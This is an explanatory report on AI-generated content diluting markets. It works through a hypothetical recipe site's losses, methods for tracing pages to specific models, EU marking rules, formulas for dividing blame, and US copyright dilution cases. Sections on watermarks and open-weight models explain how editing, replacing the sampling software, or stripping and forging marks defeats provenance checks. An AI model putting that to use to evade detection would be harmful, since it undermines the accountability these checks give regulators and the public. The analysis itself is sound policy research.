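The comparison with a similar site put the invented recipe site's loss from generated pages at $22,200 a month. That figure covers all generated content, whichever models wrote it. To hold one company to account, an investigator has to find out which models wrote the pages, which more evidence can show. Deciding who should pay also requires a rule for dividing the blame among the model's maker, the person who uploaded the pages, the network that paid for the adverts and the site that ranked them.

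The investigator can estimate each model's share from a sample of page views, without identifying the model behind every page. If 400 randomly drawn views of generated pages split evenly between two models, each model's true share is probably between 45% and 55%. Each percentage point is worth $222 a month, so the sampling error is about $1,100 a month either way. Identifying the model behind each sampled page is the difficult part.

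### Watermarks

A language model writes by choosing among likely next words, and many of these choices are random. A watermark replaces the randomness with a calculation based on a secret key and the preceding words. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can test whether the words match the calculation more closely than they would by chance. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of this method, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 as SynthID-Text.

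*AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) gives a simplified example from the lead researcher on OpenAI's watermark. Without the watermark, a model would finish "The weather today is" with "warm" or "cold" equally often. Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half cut it to 30%. Across all keys the two words remain equally likely, but any one key favours one of them. If a text contains 200 such choices, the key's favoured word will appear in about 140 of them, compared with about 100 in an unmarked text. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. With only 20 choices, the expected counts are 14 and 10, so marked and unmarked texts are easy to confuse.

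Short passages are therefore hard to test. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target false-positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token passages about psychology. It did worse on mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words. Many recipes and most product reviews are short, so the detector would probably miss many watermarked ones.

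Editing also weakens the mark. 樊 reports that replacing 10% of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms cut OpenAI's detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. Anthropic expects its mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. The Next Web (2026) notes that Anthropic had published no error rates for its watermark by mid-August.

These errors distort the comparison between makers. Suppose models A and B each wrote 500 of the invented site's thousand thin pages, and the detectors catch 95% of A's pages but only 66% of B's, perhaps because B's uploader changes more words. The investigator would find 475 pages by A and 330 by B, and conclude that A wrote 59% of them. Correcting for each detector's sensitivity would restore the even split, but only if someone had measured it on recipes that people had edited in the usual ways.

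Differences in watermark coverage matter even more. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists watermarks for its current models worldwide, including text that customers generate through its API (the connection that lets other software call a model). OpenAI adds a watermark by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU. Its API customers have to switch it on, which a content farm has no reason to do. A count of watermarks on the web today could therefore find far more text from Claude than from GPT, and make Anthropic look more to blame, even if content farms used both equally.

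A detected mark also doesn't show that the model's contribution did any harm. Anthropic's mark can't distinguish a page that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited, so a carefully tested recipe that its author asked Claude to rewrite could count against Anthropic just as a thin page would. If an uploader generates a page with one model and has a second model rewrite it, probably only the second maker's mark will remain.

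### Signed records, style and logs

Anthropic and OpenAI both use C2PA, an open standard for attaching a cryptographically signed record of origin to a file. Both companies offer free public tools for checking these records. A valid record is strong evidence of which company's software handled the file, but taking a screenshot or changing the file's format can remove it. Text pasted into a web page has no file to attach a record to, so on the recipe pages a signature might identify the model that generated the soup image but not the one that wrote the instructions.

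Writing style is the only evidence that requires no cooperation from the makers. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* tested it by collecting stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models by 11 companies, then asking other models to name the company behind each text. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but only 35% of the texts from the other eight companies. It identified the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Style can therefore help identify a large company, but can't yet show whether its newest model wrote the pages.

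Those texts were unedited and included no recipes or reviews. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites a classifier that picked the right one of five chat systems 97.1% of the time. Using only formatting, such as headings and bullet points, it was right 73.1% of the time, but a recipe site that puts every upload into its own template would remove that clue. A classifier trained on only five systems will also assign text from a sixth to one of the five. According to the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), the results also depend on the user's instructions and the model's settings. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that methods for identifying the source model in one language don't always work in another.

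Makers could settle many cases with their own logs. A maker that stores its outputs could search them for the text of a thin page, find the account that requested it and count how many others that account requested. It couldn't see which outputs the customer published or how many people read them. It may also have deleted the records, and privacy law limits what it can share with outsiders. Makers' reports on accounts they have banned for abuse show that certain kinds of misuse happen, but not how common they are, because makers choose which cases to describe and miss others.

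| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | One maker's model probably chose many of the words | Who used the model, or whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it |
| Signed record | Which company's software handled a file | Anything about pasted text or a stripped file |
| Style | Which large company's model probably wrote an unedited text | The exact version, and most smaller makers |
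| Logs | Which account requested a text, and when | Whether anyone published or read it, and anything written on another maker's model |

### Open-weight models and imitators

Some makers publish their model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run it on their own computers. The maker then has no logs of that use. The software that picks each word usually adds the watermark, and somebody who runs the model can replace that software. A spammer with an open-weight model can therefore avoid two of the four kinds of evidence without editing the text.

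Style is less useful too, because some models write like others. A model trained on a stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation, can pick up that model's habits. In the test of 34 models, the three best detectors attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Fable 5.2 had correctly attributed 93% and 77% of the texts from the two previous Kimi releases to Moonshot. Anthropic has accused both companies of distilling Claude, and the errors are consistent with that. Detectors might also default to a familiar model when a text comes from an unfamiliar one, but the K3 and GLM-5.3 texts shared specific habits with Claude's, including its dry wit.

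The correction that researchers use for an AI detector's errors can be nearly useless for these mistakes. Suppose Claude and Kimi K3 wrote all the generated pages on a site, and a style detector labels 98% of Claude's pages and 89% of Kimi's "Claude". If it labels 95% of all the pages "Claude", the corrected estimate is that Claude wrote (95 − 89)/(98 − 89), or 67%, of them. If it labels 94%, the estimate falls to 56%. An error of one point in the share labeled "Claude" therefore changes the estimate by eleven points. Anthropic's watermark could help to tell the two models' pages apart, provided that training on Claude's text doesn't pass the mark on to other models.

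The maker of the imitated model might still bear some responsibility, because the imitator, Kimi, might have been worse without it. To show this, an investigator would have to find that people would have published fewer thin recipes if Kimi had been weaker. That seems unlikely, since much older models could already write a passable recipe for banana bread.

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their audio, image, video and text output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as AI-generated. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and, after an amendment extended the deadline, to systems already on the market since 2 December 2026. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, nobody has to label content from before August retroactively, so most of the generated text now on the web will never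 carry a mark.

The code of practice that accompanies the Act was published on 10 June 2026 and describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the duty is binding. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, dates the Commission's final guidelines on Article 50 to 20 July and puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

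Under the code, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) summarises it, providers must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens and put at least two kinds of mark, such as a signed record and a watermark, on most other content. Logging outputs is optional, although the first draft required it where necessary. Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks that independent researchers can use free of charge and without volume limits. By 2 February 2027 the providers' detection systems must work together, for example through a shared detector. Until then, an investigator has to apply to each provider and test every page once per provider.

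The invented recipe site may not get access to watermark detection. The law firm PLMJ reads the code as restricting detection for free-form text to specialists, and Anthropic's list of eligible organisations covers regulators, news media and researchers but not ordinary websites. Cooks may not see a label either. Article 50(4) requires publishers to disclose generated text only when it informs the public on matters of public interest, which a lentil soup recipe is unlikely to do. Even for text that does, publishers don't have to disclose it if a person has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility.

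The code also does little about open-weight models. Slaughter and May (2026) note that it only encourages companies that supply a model on its own to build marking into it, because Article 50 applies to complete AI systems. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and xAI do not seem to be on its list. These four must still comply with Article 50 for systems they offer in the EU, but would have to show that their own method is adequate.

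CEPA, a think tank, reports that the United States has no federal marking requirement, that California requires large providers to mark images, video and audio but not text, and that China's marking rules are stricter than the EU's.

If enough makers comply, the marks will make it easier to find out which company's model wrote a page, but they won't determine who pays for the damage. A provider can be fined for failing to mark its output, but one that marks everything owes nothing under Article 50 for the time people waste on its customers' pages.

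### What withdrawing a model would change

Suppose the investigator finds that pages written by model A received half of the views of generated pages on the invented site. If the loss is divided in proportion to views, A's share of the $22,200 is $11,100 a month. This assumes that cooks lose the same amount of time on each view of a generated page, and that A also accounts for half of the generated pages they only scroll past.

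That figure isn't what people would save if A's maker withdrew it, because some uploaders would switch to another model. Suppose the uploaders who would switch account for 80% of A's views, and that their new pages would get as many views as the old ones. If $L$ is the total loss, $s$ is A's share of generated views and $r$ is its replaceability, the saving is

$$L\,s\,(1-r) = 22{,}200 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 2{,}220$$

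or about $2,200 a month. The attributable share of a cause is the part of the loss that would not have occurred without it. Model A's attributable share is therefore 10%, although its pages get half the views. If the other model's pages ranked better and got 25% more views, the saving would be zero, since 0.8 × 1.25 is 1.

Nobody has published a replaceability figure for the kind of bulk writing that content farms do, but outages and bans give some indication. Financial analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts when the country blocked ChatGPT in 2023, so they can't all have found a substitute at once, though far more models are available now. An outage of a few hours would understate switching, because an uploader can wait. It would be better to track the uploaders whose accounts a maker bans. If they returned to the recipe site a month later with as many pages in a different style, replaceability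 would be close to 100%. The maker and the site would have to compare records for this test.

A model is harder to replace when it does something others can't. In October 2022 the NovelAI generator was unusually good at drawing in the style of Japanese comics, and withdrawing it that month would probably have kept many images off Pixiv. A year later, withdrawing it might have had much less effect.

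Rules that bind every maker have a larger effect than rules for one maker. Suppose all the companies that sell access to their models blocked them from writing recipes in bulk, and the uploaders responsible for 30% of generated views switched to open-weight models. The block would still prevent 70% of the loss, or $15,540 a month. Withdrawing A alone saves $2,220 a month, and a regulator who looked only at that figure would wrongly conclude that regulating makers would achieve little.

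### When the harm has a threshold

Generated content sometimes causes harm only above a certain amount. In the lemons example, the good cookbook authors kept selling until bad books passed 40% of the market. Suppose thin pages on the recipe site don't harm cooks until a typical search returns more than ten of them, and every search then takes four seconds longer.

If models A and B each supply 15 thin pages per search, withdrawing either one leaves 15, which is still more than ten, so nothing improves. Withdrawing both saves the whole $22,200. The two models together therefore cause all of the loss, although each maker can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model alone would make no difference.

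If A and B each supply eight pages instead, withdrawing either one brings the total below the threshold and prevents the $22,200 loss. The savings from the two separate withdrawals then add up to $44,400, twice the actual loss.

Dividing the loss by views can also be misleading when the loss depends on a threshold. If A supplies 25 thin pages and B supplies five, B's pages make no difference to the loss, with or without A's. Dividing by pages or views would still assign B's maker a sixth of the loss, or $3,700.

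### Four rules for dividing a joint loss

To compare the rules, suppose again that there is no threshold and that B supplies the other half of the generated views. Eighty percent of A's users would switch to B, but only 20% of B's would switch to A, perhaps because B also generates convincing photos of the food. A has 60% of the market for AI writing tools and B has 40%.

| Rule | A's maker | B's maker | Total |
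|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional share of views | $11,100 | $11,100 | $22,200 |
| Marginal contribution | $2,220 | $8,880 | $11,100 |
| Shapley value | $7,770 | $14,430 | $22,200 |
| Market share | $13,320 | $8,880 | $22,200 |

Proportional shares are the easiest to calculate and always add up to the total loss. A maker can also roughly predict its share from its own customers' activity. But this method counts every view as equally harmful, so a model that people use to write good recipes for rare allergies is assigned as much of the loss per view as one that people use for junk. It also doesn't account for what would have happened without the model.

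A model's marginal contribution is the loss that would disappear if that model were removed. It is the right figure for a government considering whether to restrict a single model, and it resembles the legal test of whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. It works badly as a way of charging for harm. The two makers together pay only half of the loss in this example, and they pay nothing in the threshold example with 15 pages each. A maker could also reduce its bill by selling a model that is easy to replace. If ten companies sold interchangeable models, each would owe almost nothing.

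The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, averages a party's marginal contribution over every order in which the parties could have arrived. With two models there are only two orders. If $v(\cdot)$ is the loss when only the listed models exist, A's value is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(A,B) - v(B)\bigr]$$

If A were the only model, it would cause its own $11,100 loss plus a fifth of B's, because 20% of B's users would use A instead. So $v(A)$ is $13,320. Similarly, 80% of A's users would use B if A didn't exist, so $v(B)$ is $11,100 plus 80% of A's $11,100, or $19,980. A adds $13,320 if it arrives first and $2,220 if it arrives after B, for an average of $7,770. B adds $19,980 if it arrives first and $8,880 if it arrives after A, for an average of $14,430.

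Shapley values always add up to the total loss, assign equal shares to parties that contribute equally, and handle thresholds sensibly. In both examples where A and B supply equal numbers of thin pages, each maker pays $11,100. Where A supplies 25 pages and B supplies five, A's maker pays the full amount.

But calculating it requires the loss under every combination of models. Ten models have 1,024 combinations, and nobody will ever observe more than a few of them, so the calculation would rest mostly on assumptions about which users would switch to which models. The result also depends on how one counts the models. If there are two models from different makers, and either would be enough to cause the whole loss, each maker pays half. If A's maker sells two versions and the court counts them separately, the loss is split equally among three models, and A's maker pays two thirds of it, or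 $14,800. Counting companies instead of models avoids this problem, though companies can also merge or split.

Market-share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1980. Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had sold DES made to the same formula, and Sindell couldn't show which one had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to proceed if she sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would then pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills.

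The rule suits cases in which no one can identify who caused a particular harm, and sales figures are easier to get than the source of every recipe. It is fair only on average, across many lawsuits. A company with 20% of DES sales presumably caused about 20% of the injuries, so its total payments would roughly match the harm it had done.

That reasoning fits AI models less well. The DES pills were interchangeable and carried the same risk, while one AI maker's customers may be mostly programmers and another's mostly marketers. In the table, A's maker pays more than B's because A sells more for other purposes, even though the two models wrote equal shares of the thin pages. An open-weight model that people download free has no sales, however many content farms run it. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the same court held that each company owes only its own share, so nobody would pay the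 shares of makers outside the lawsuit. The DES pills also allegedly did harm when women took them as directed, whereas thin recipe pages do harm because of what uploaders and websites do with ordinary text.

A reasonable approach is to use different rules for different decisions. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a model needs its marginal contribution, measured for the makers together as well as one at a time. For a levy on many makers, the proportional share of views is probably good enough wherever the harm grows steadily with volume, and it depends on far fewer guesses than the Shapley value. Market share is worth using only when neither marks nor style can identify the models. (Copyright suits raise further questions about which losses a maker can be liable for at all.)

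### Uploaders, advertising networks and platforms

All four rules above charge only the model makers, though the uploader, the advertising network and the site also contributed to the loss. If removing any one of these four parties would eliminate the loss, each has a marginal contribution of $22,200 and a Shapley value of a quarter of that, or $5,550. The split is equal because every party is treated as indispensable, and it does not reflect what each party intended.

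Some of the parties are easier to replace than others. An uploader can switch models and usually find another advertising network. If recipe spam remains profitable, another uploader may replace one who leaves. But only the platform decides what it publishes and how it ranks the pages. Measured by marginal contribution, the platform therefore bears most of the responsibility, even though it wrote nothing and may be losing users because of the pages.

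The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The recipe site could limit new accounts to five uploads a day for very little money. The model maker would have to guess which requests for soup recipes would end up on a content farm, and its wrong guesses would inconvenience legitimate users such as cookbook editors. Advertisers may also be able to avoid most slop by choosing sites carefully, since the advertising industry's own study found that some spent a far smaller share of their money on it than others.

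On this reasoning, platforms and advertisers should bear more responsibility for thin recipes than model makers. Makers have a stronger claim to be blameless when they can't tell good uses from bad than when a single account requests 50,000 product reviews by invented customers.

The law hasn't settled who would be liable if somebody strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it, a question raised by Slaughter and May. It could be the platform that carried the deepfake or the provider whose marks didn't survive. The code requires providers to forbid their users to remove marks, but doesn't make providers responsible for what third parties do. Forged marks could cause a similar dispute, because someone who could imitate a maker's watermark could make that maker look responsible for pages its model never wrote. A study of marking methods for the European Commission (2026) counts resistance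 to forgery as part of a method's reliability.

### The data an outsider would need

An investigator with no special access can estimate how much of a site's text is generated and roughly guess which large companies' models produced it. But calculating A's $11,100 and $2,200 requires records that companies keep private.

| Data | Who holds it | How an outside researcher could get it |
|---|---|---|
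| Watermark detectors and their error rates on short and edited text | Model makers | The EU code gives researchers access to the detectors |
| Number of accounts that generate pages in bulk, and what they do after a ban | Model makers | No general right of access |
| Matches between a sample of web pages and stored outputs | Model makers | No general right of access |
| How often each page appeared in results, and how often people opened it | Platforms | The EU's Digital Services Act, for very large platforms only |
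| Upload times, linked accounts and removed pages | Platforms | The same |
| Search times and abandoned searches, before and after generated pages arrived | Platforms | The same |
| Payments to each site | Advertising networks | No general right of access |

The Digital Services Act offers the broadest access to platform data. Article 40 covers online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data from them, under a detailed procedure that took effect in October 2025. Unvetted researchers can also request data that is already public on the platform. Vetted researchers must be independent of commercial interests, which would exclude the detector firms and marketing agencies behind several of the best-known counts.

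Research under Article 40 must concern "systemic risks" in the EU. The Act's list of these includes threats to elections, public health and fundamental rights, but not slower searches. A researcher could argue that dilution falls under consumer protection, which the Act names among the fundamental rights. The platform can also ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets, and a search engine might well make that claim about its ranking data. Requests can go unanswered, as Science Feedback found. Article 40 doesn't cover the invented recipe site, which is far too small.

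Model makers fall outside these rules unless their own service counts as a very large platform or search engine. The AI Act lets the Commission demand information from makers of general-purpose models, but not pass their usage logs to researchers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office has told makers that analysing how people use a model can be part of their post-release monitoring. If makers did this for bulk text generation, they could publish totals, such as how many accounts generated more than a thousand web pages in a month, without revealing anyone's prompts. They could also report how many banned customers came back under a new name.

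## Proving dilution in court

Authors and publishers in the United States have sued AI companies over dilution, and judges have asked them for much the same evidence that an economist would want. The lawsuits are formally about the books and articles that Meta, OpenAI and other companies copied to train their models, often without permission. US copyright law generally forbids such copying unless it counts as "fair use". Judges decide this by weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the work's potential market or value.

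Dilution falls under the fourth fair use factor, which the Supreme Court has called the most important. If people use a model trained on a thousand romance novels to publish ten thousand new ones, and the original thousand then sell fewer copies, the copying may have harmed their market even if the model never reproduces a page of them. Judges also ask what would happen if the same kind of copying became widespread. A model's maker therefore probably can't defend itself by arguing that its customers would have switched to a rival model trained on the same books, even though that kind of switching cut model A's contribution on the invented recipe site to a fifth of its share.

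### How lawful books could harm a market

In May 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office endorsed the dilution theory in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, while admitting that it was "uncharted territory". The Office pointed out that the statute covers any "effect" on the market, and argued that thousands of generated romances would probably reduce sales of the human-written ones used to train the model. It also expected that readers would have more trouble finding authors' works and that royalty pools would pay each musician less. As an example, it cited a musician charged with fraudulently streaming thousands of AI songs to collect more than $10 million in royalties. That case is weak evidence for dilution by ordinary listening, because fake streams would have drained the pool even if people had written the songs.

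Judge Vince Chhabria set out the theory in more detail the following month in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Thirteen authors, mostly famous novelists, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Chhabria's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Training on copyrighted books makes a model better at writing long, creative text.
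2. People can use the model to produce books in a fraction of the usual time.
3. Those books take sales from the books in the training data, or crowd the shops so that readers don't notice them.
4. Authors then have less reason to write, which is the harm that copyright exists to prevent.

Generated books can dilute a market without copying anything from existing ones. Chhabria called this harm "indirect" substitution, and argued that someone who buys a generated romance instead of a human one is still substituting one for the other. Courts seldom had to consider it before because one similar book hardly affects another. According to Legal Newsline, Chhabria wrote that no other use had nearly as much potential to flood a market as training language models.

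He expected only some authors to suffer. Readers who want Agatha Christie will still buy her books, but a flood of generated books could keep "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed. He thought gardening books, news articles and typical romance or spy novels were more vulnerable than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them.

Chhabria also specified that the market should be compared with one in which language models exist but were trained without copyrighted books. Suppose, with invented numbers, that generated romances reduce human novelists' sales by 100 in every 1,000, and that models trained only on out-of-copyright books would have reduced them by 70. The copying is then responsible for 30 of the 100 lost sales. An economist who compared the market before and after ChatGPT would measure all 100.

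### What the *Kadrey* authors didn't prove

The authors lost, having argued mainly that Llama could reproduce their text and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected the first argument because neither side's expert got Llama to repeat more than 50 words from any of the books. He considered the second circular, because every copier who doesn't pay deprives the owner of the fee for that use.

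The authors presented almost nothing on dilution. They hadn't raised it in their complaint or their motion for judgment, according to Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors Revenge*. One of their experts briefly discussed reports of AI books "flooding Amazon". Meta had data showing that Llama's launch had no effect on the authors' sales, according to Mass Law Blog. A company that claims fair use has to prove it, but Meta had offered some evidence about the market and the authors gave no meaningful evidence in reply. Chhabria therefore ruled for Meta, but predicted that authors with better evidence would often win.

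Meta's sales data showed no effect on the plaintiffs, but most of them were famous, and by Chhabria's own reasoning a flood of generated books should affect famous authors least. The data are therefore weak evidence that other authors are unaffected.

Mass Law Blog lists what future plaintiffs would have to show. That list, together with Chhabria's counterfactual, only partly matches the earlier research on the book market.

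| Question for the court | What the book-market studies offer |
|---|---|
| Can this company's model produce full-length books in the plaintiffs' genre, and will it? | Little, because they measured AI text from all models together |
| Do such books reach the market in large numbers? | Good evidence for self-published e-books |
| Do readers choose them instead of the plaintiffs' books? | Suggestive evidence, from the fall in earnings of novels with no AI text in most genres |
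| Would a model trained without copyrighted books have done less damage? | Almost nothing |

Finding out whether training on copyrighted books makes a model's novels take more sales from human-written ones needs an experiment. Researchers could train two models of the same size, one with copyrighted books and one without, have each write novels, and offer both sets to readers alongside human-written ones. The 2025 study *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* bears on this, but it measured readers' preferences between passages rather than sales.

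Individual authors will also struggle to detect their own losses. If a novelist's sales typically swing by 30% from year to year for unrelated reasons, a 5% loss from generated books would be indistinguishable from normal variation. Averaged over 1,000 novelists whose swings are independent, the random variation shrinks to about 1%, and a 5% loss becomes detectable. This favours class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of thousands. But the theory predicts very different losses for famous and unknown authors, so an average may describe few members of the class.

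### Is lost custom a copyright injury?

Two days before *Kadrey*, Judge William Alsup had rejected an argument based on this kind of harm in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another authors' lawsuit in the same court. He also found that training on books was fair use (Ballard Spahr, 2025). He likened the complaint to objecting that "training schoolchildren to write well" leads to more competing books, and held that copyright law isn't concerned with such competition.

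Chhabria replied that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless books. The Copyright Office had similarly argued in its report that a student has to buy or borrow books and remembers them imperfectly, while training involves perfect copies and produces a model that writes at superhuman speed.

Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that courts should ask which feature of the copying caused the loss instead of looking at scale. His article's abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (2026). Under his proposal, the loss counts if it comes from an author's protected expression or from a market that copyright reserves to the owner, but not if the new work competes through genre, facts or a general style, which anyone may use. If a gardener buys a generated guide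 for its facts about pruning tomatoes, the author of an older guide has no claim under Yoo's rule, however many such guides people generate.

The Authors Alliance, a group of authors that supports fair use, made a similar argument in a court brief and warned that the rule would spread beyond AI, as Kang (2026) recounts in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. For example, a publisher might sue the maker of a grammar checker because its developers copied novels to build it and it then helped thousands of people finish their own. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave the example of Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* romances and can't use copyright to stop people from selling romances that copy nothing from hers. Wayne Brough of the R Street Institute, a think tank, takes the same position in *Market Dilution or Market Delusion*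 (2026), starting from the principle that copyright covers an author's expression and leaves ideas and information open to all.

Meta had precedents for this view. In *Sega v. Accolade*, Accolade copied code from Sega, a console maker, to learn how to write compatible games, and the court indicated that this was probably fair use even though the games would compete with Sega's. Chhabria distinguished that case because Accolade wanted only the functional parts of the code, whereas a language model learns from the order and choice of words, which is how writers express themselves. If generated novels sell better because of that training, they benefit from the expression that copyright protects.

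This is also the authors' best answer to Yoo, but it doesn't fully meet his objection. It shows that the model was trained on protected expression, whereas Yoo asks what draws readers to the generated books. Suppose someone buys a generated spy novel for its brisk dialogue, which the model learned from thousands of spy novels without copying a line. Chhabria would count the lost sale, but Yoo probably wouldn't. Better sales data can't settle that disagreement, because both sides could agree on how many sales the authors lost and still disagree about which ones count.

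Authors and publishers have evidence that AI developers expected such losses. Kang reports that entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that genre novelists would increasingly worry about OpenAI's models "substituting for them on Amazon". The forecast can't establish how many sales anyone lost, but it makes it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

Opponents also argue that the theory would severely hold back AI. Scenario, an AI company, told the Copyright Office that counting competition with a whole class of works could amount to a ban. Chhabria called the idea that copyright rulings would stop AI "ridiculous", because a company that loses on fair use can usually continue by paying for licences. Those licences may be hard to get, though. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on them, then found that individual authors usually held the rights to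 their books and that no organisation could license them collectively.

### The Third Circuit's decision in *Ross*

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner, Thomson Reuters, on 29 September 2026. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the legal points in court opinions. A start-up called ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from the opinions themselves, which anyone may copy freely. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos and based many of their questions on headnotes. The trial court found that ROSS had copied 2,243 headnotes.

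Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case" and held that the copying wasn't fair use. ROSS aimed to compete directly with Westlaw, advertised against it and won over some of its law-firm customers. Thomson Reuters could name its competitor and point to those customers, so the harm was replacement rather than dilution. The judges didn't have to decide whether a flood of lawful works by thousands of people can count as market harm. ROSS's software also generated no new text, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that this wasn't a generative AI case.

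The decision may still help authors. ROSS answered its users with public court opinions, not headnotes. The trial court still found harm to the market for legal research, according to Ballard Spahr, and the appeals court upheld its judgment. Authors can therefore argue that copying during training may harm a market even if the product never shows customers a protected sentence. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. An AI company would answer that ROSS built one product for the same purpose as Westlaw, whereas a chatbot has many uses and most of its users never publish a novel.

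The trial court in *Ross* also held that an effect on a potential market for AI training data was enough, a kind of harm that Chhabria had rejected as circular. If other judges agree with *Ross*, authors could win by showing that AI companies pay for training text, without proving that anyone bought a generated book.

In April 2026 the same appeals court held that UpCodes, a website that republished building standards word for word, was probably protected by fair use. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* attributes that result to the standards body's failure to prove that UpCodes had taken its market.

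### The OpenAI litigation

The largest pending test is a group of lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, which Judge Sidney Stein is hearing in New York. The plaintiffs include the *New York Times*, the Authors Guild, and novelists such as George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, who want to represent a class of authors. The court had not approved the class as of 20 November 2026. The *Ross* decision doesn't bind Stein, because New York is in a different federal circuit.

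On 1 September the Justice Department filed a statement urging Stein to hold that training on copyrighted writing is fair use. It called Chhabria's treatment of the fourth factor "deeply flawed" (IPWatchdog, *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security*, 2026). According to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), the department argued that training a model and publishing its output are separate uses, so harm from the output shouldn't count against the training. It also argued that a new book doesn't harm the market for an old one, in the sense that copyright law recognises, just by being in the same genre.

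Separating the two uses would rule out dilution almost by definition, because nobody loses a sale at the moment a company copies a book for training. Authors can reply that the statute concerns the effect of the copying on the market, and that effects often come later and through other people. The department's point about genre is stronger and is essentially Yoo's.

The department also argued that only the largest companies could afford to license everything, so a ruling for the authors would entrench them. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, agrees with most of the statement and adds that licensing can't scale to the trillions of words and word fragments that the most advanced models need. Sag, a law professor who has long argued that such training is fair use, also points out that Chhabria's remarks on dilution were dicta, meaning that they weren't necessary to the result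 and don't bind other judges. The Justice Department's views don't bind judges either, so Stein is free to ignore them. ROSS cited the statement to the Third Circuit, where Thomson Reuters replied that the statement didn't support ROSS's defence (Law360, *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*). ROSS lost.

Two federal bodies have therefore taken opposite positions on dilution, and outside groups are also divided. Kang counts 56 briefs from outside groups in the OpenAI case: 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and 8 for neither. At least 44 of them discuss dilution. The Association of American Publishers warned that its members could lose revenue and visibility to AI books built on theirs. The fair use dispute was still going on when Kang surveyed the briefs on 20 November.

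### Losses that copyright leaves out

Even a complete victory for the authors would leave out most of the people harmed by dilution. The cooks who lose $22,200 worth of time a month on the invented recipe site have no copyright to sue over, and neither do readers who struggle to find a good novel. The readers' difficulty matters in court mainly if it reduces a copyright owner's sales. Benefits to the public, however, can help the defendant. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the court counted it in Meta's favour that its models would probably help people to create new works.

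Authors whose books weren't copied have no claim either. A novelist who first publishes in 2027 will compete with generated novels but can't sue over models whose training ended in 2026. Chhabria worried most about the next Agatha Christie, who may well be in this position.

A model maker can also cause dilution without infringing copyright. If a company trained a model only on licensed and out-of-copyright books, and people used it to publish just as many romances, human novelists would lose just as many sales. The same would be true if OpenAI lost its case and bought licences for all its training data. Novelists whose books were in the data would get a fee, which might or might not cover their lost sales, and readers would still have as many generated books to sort through.

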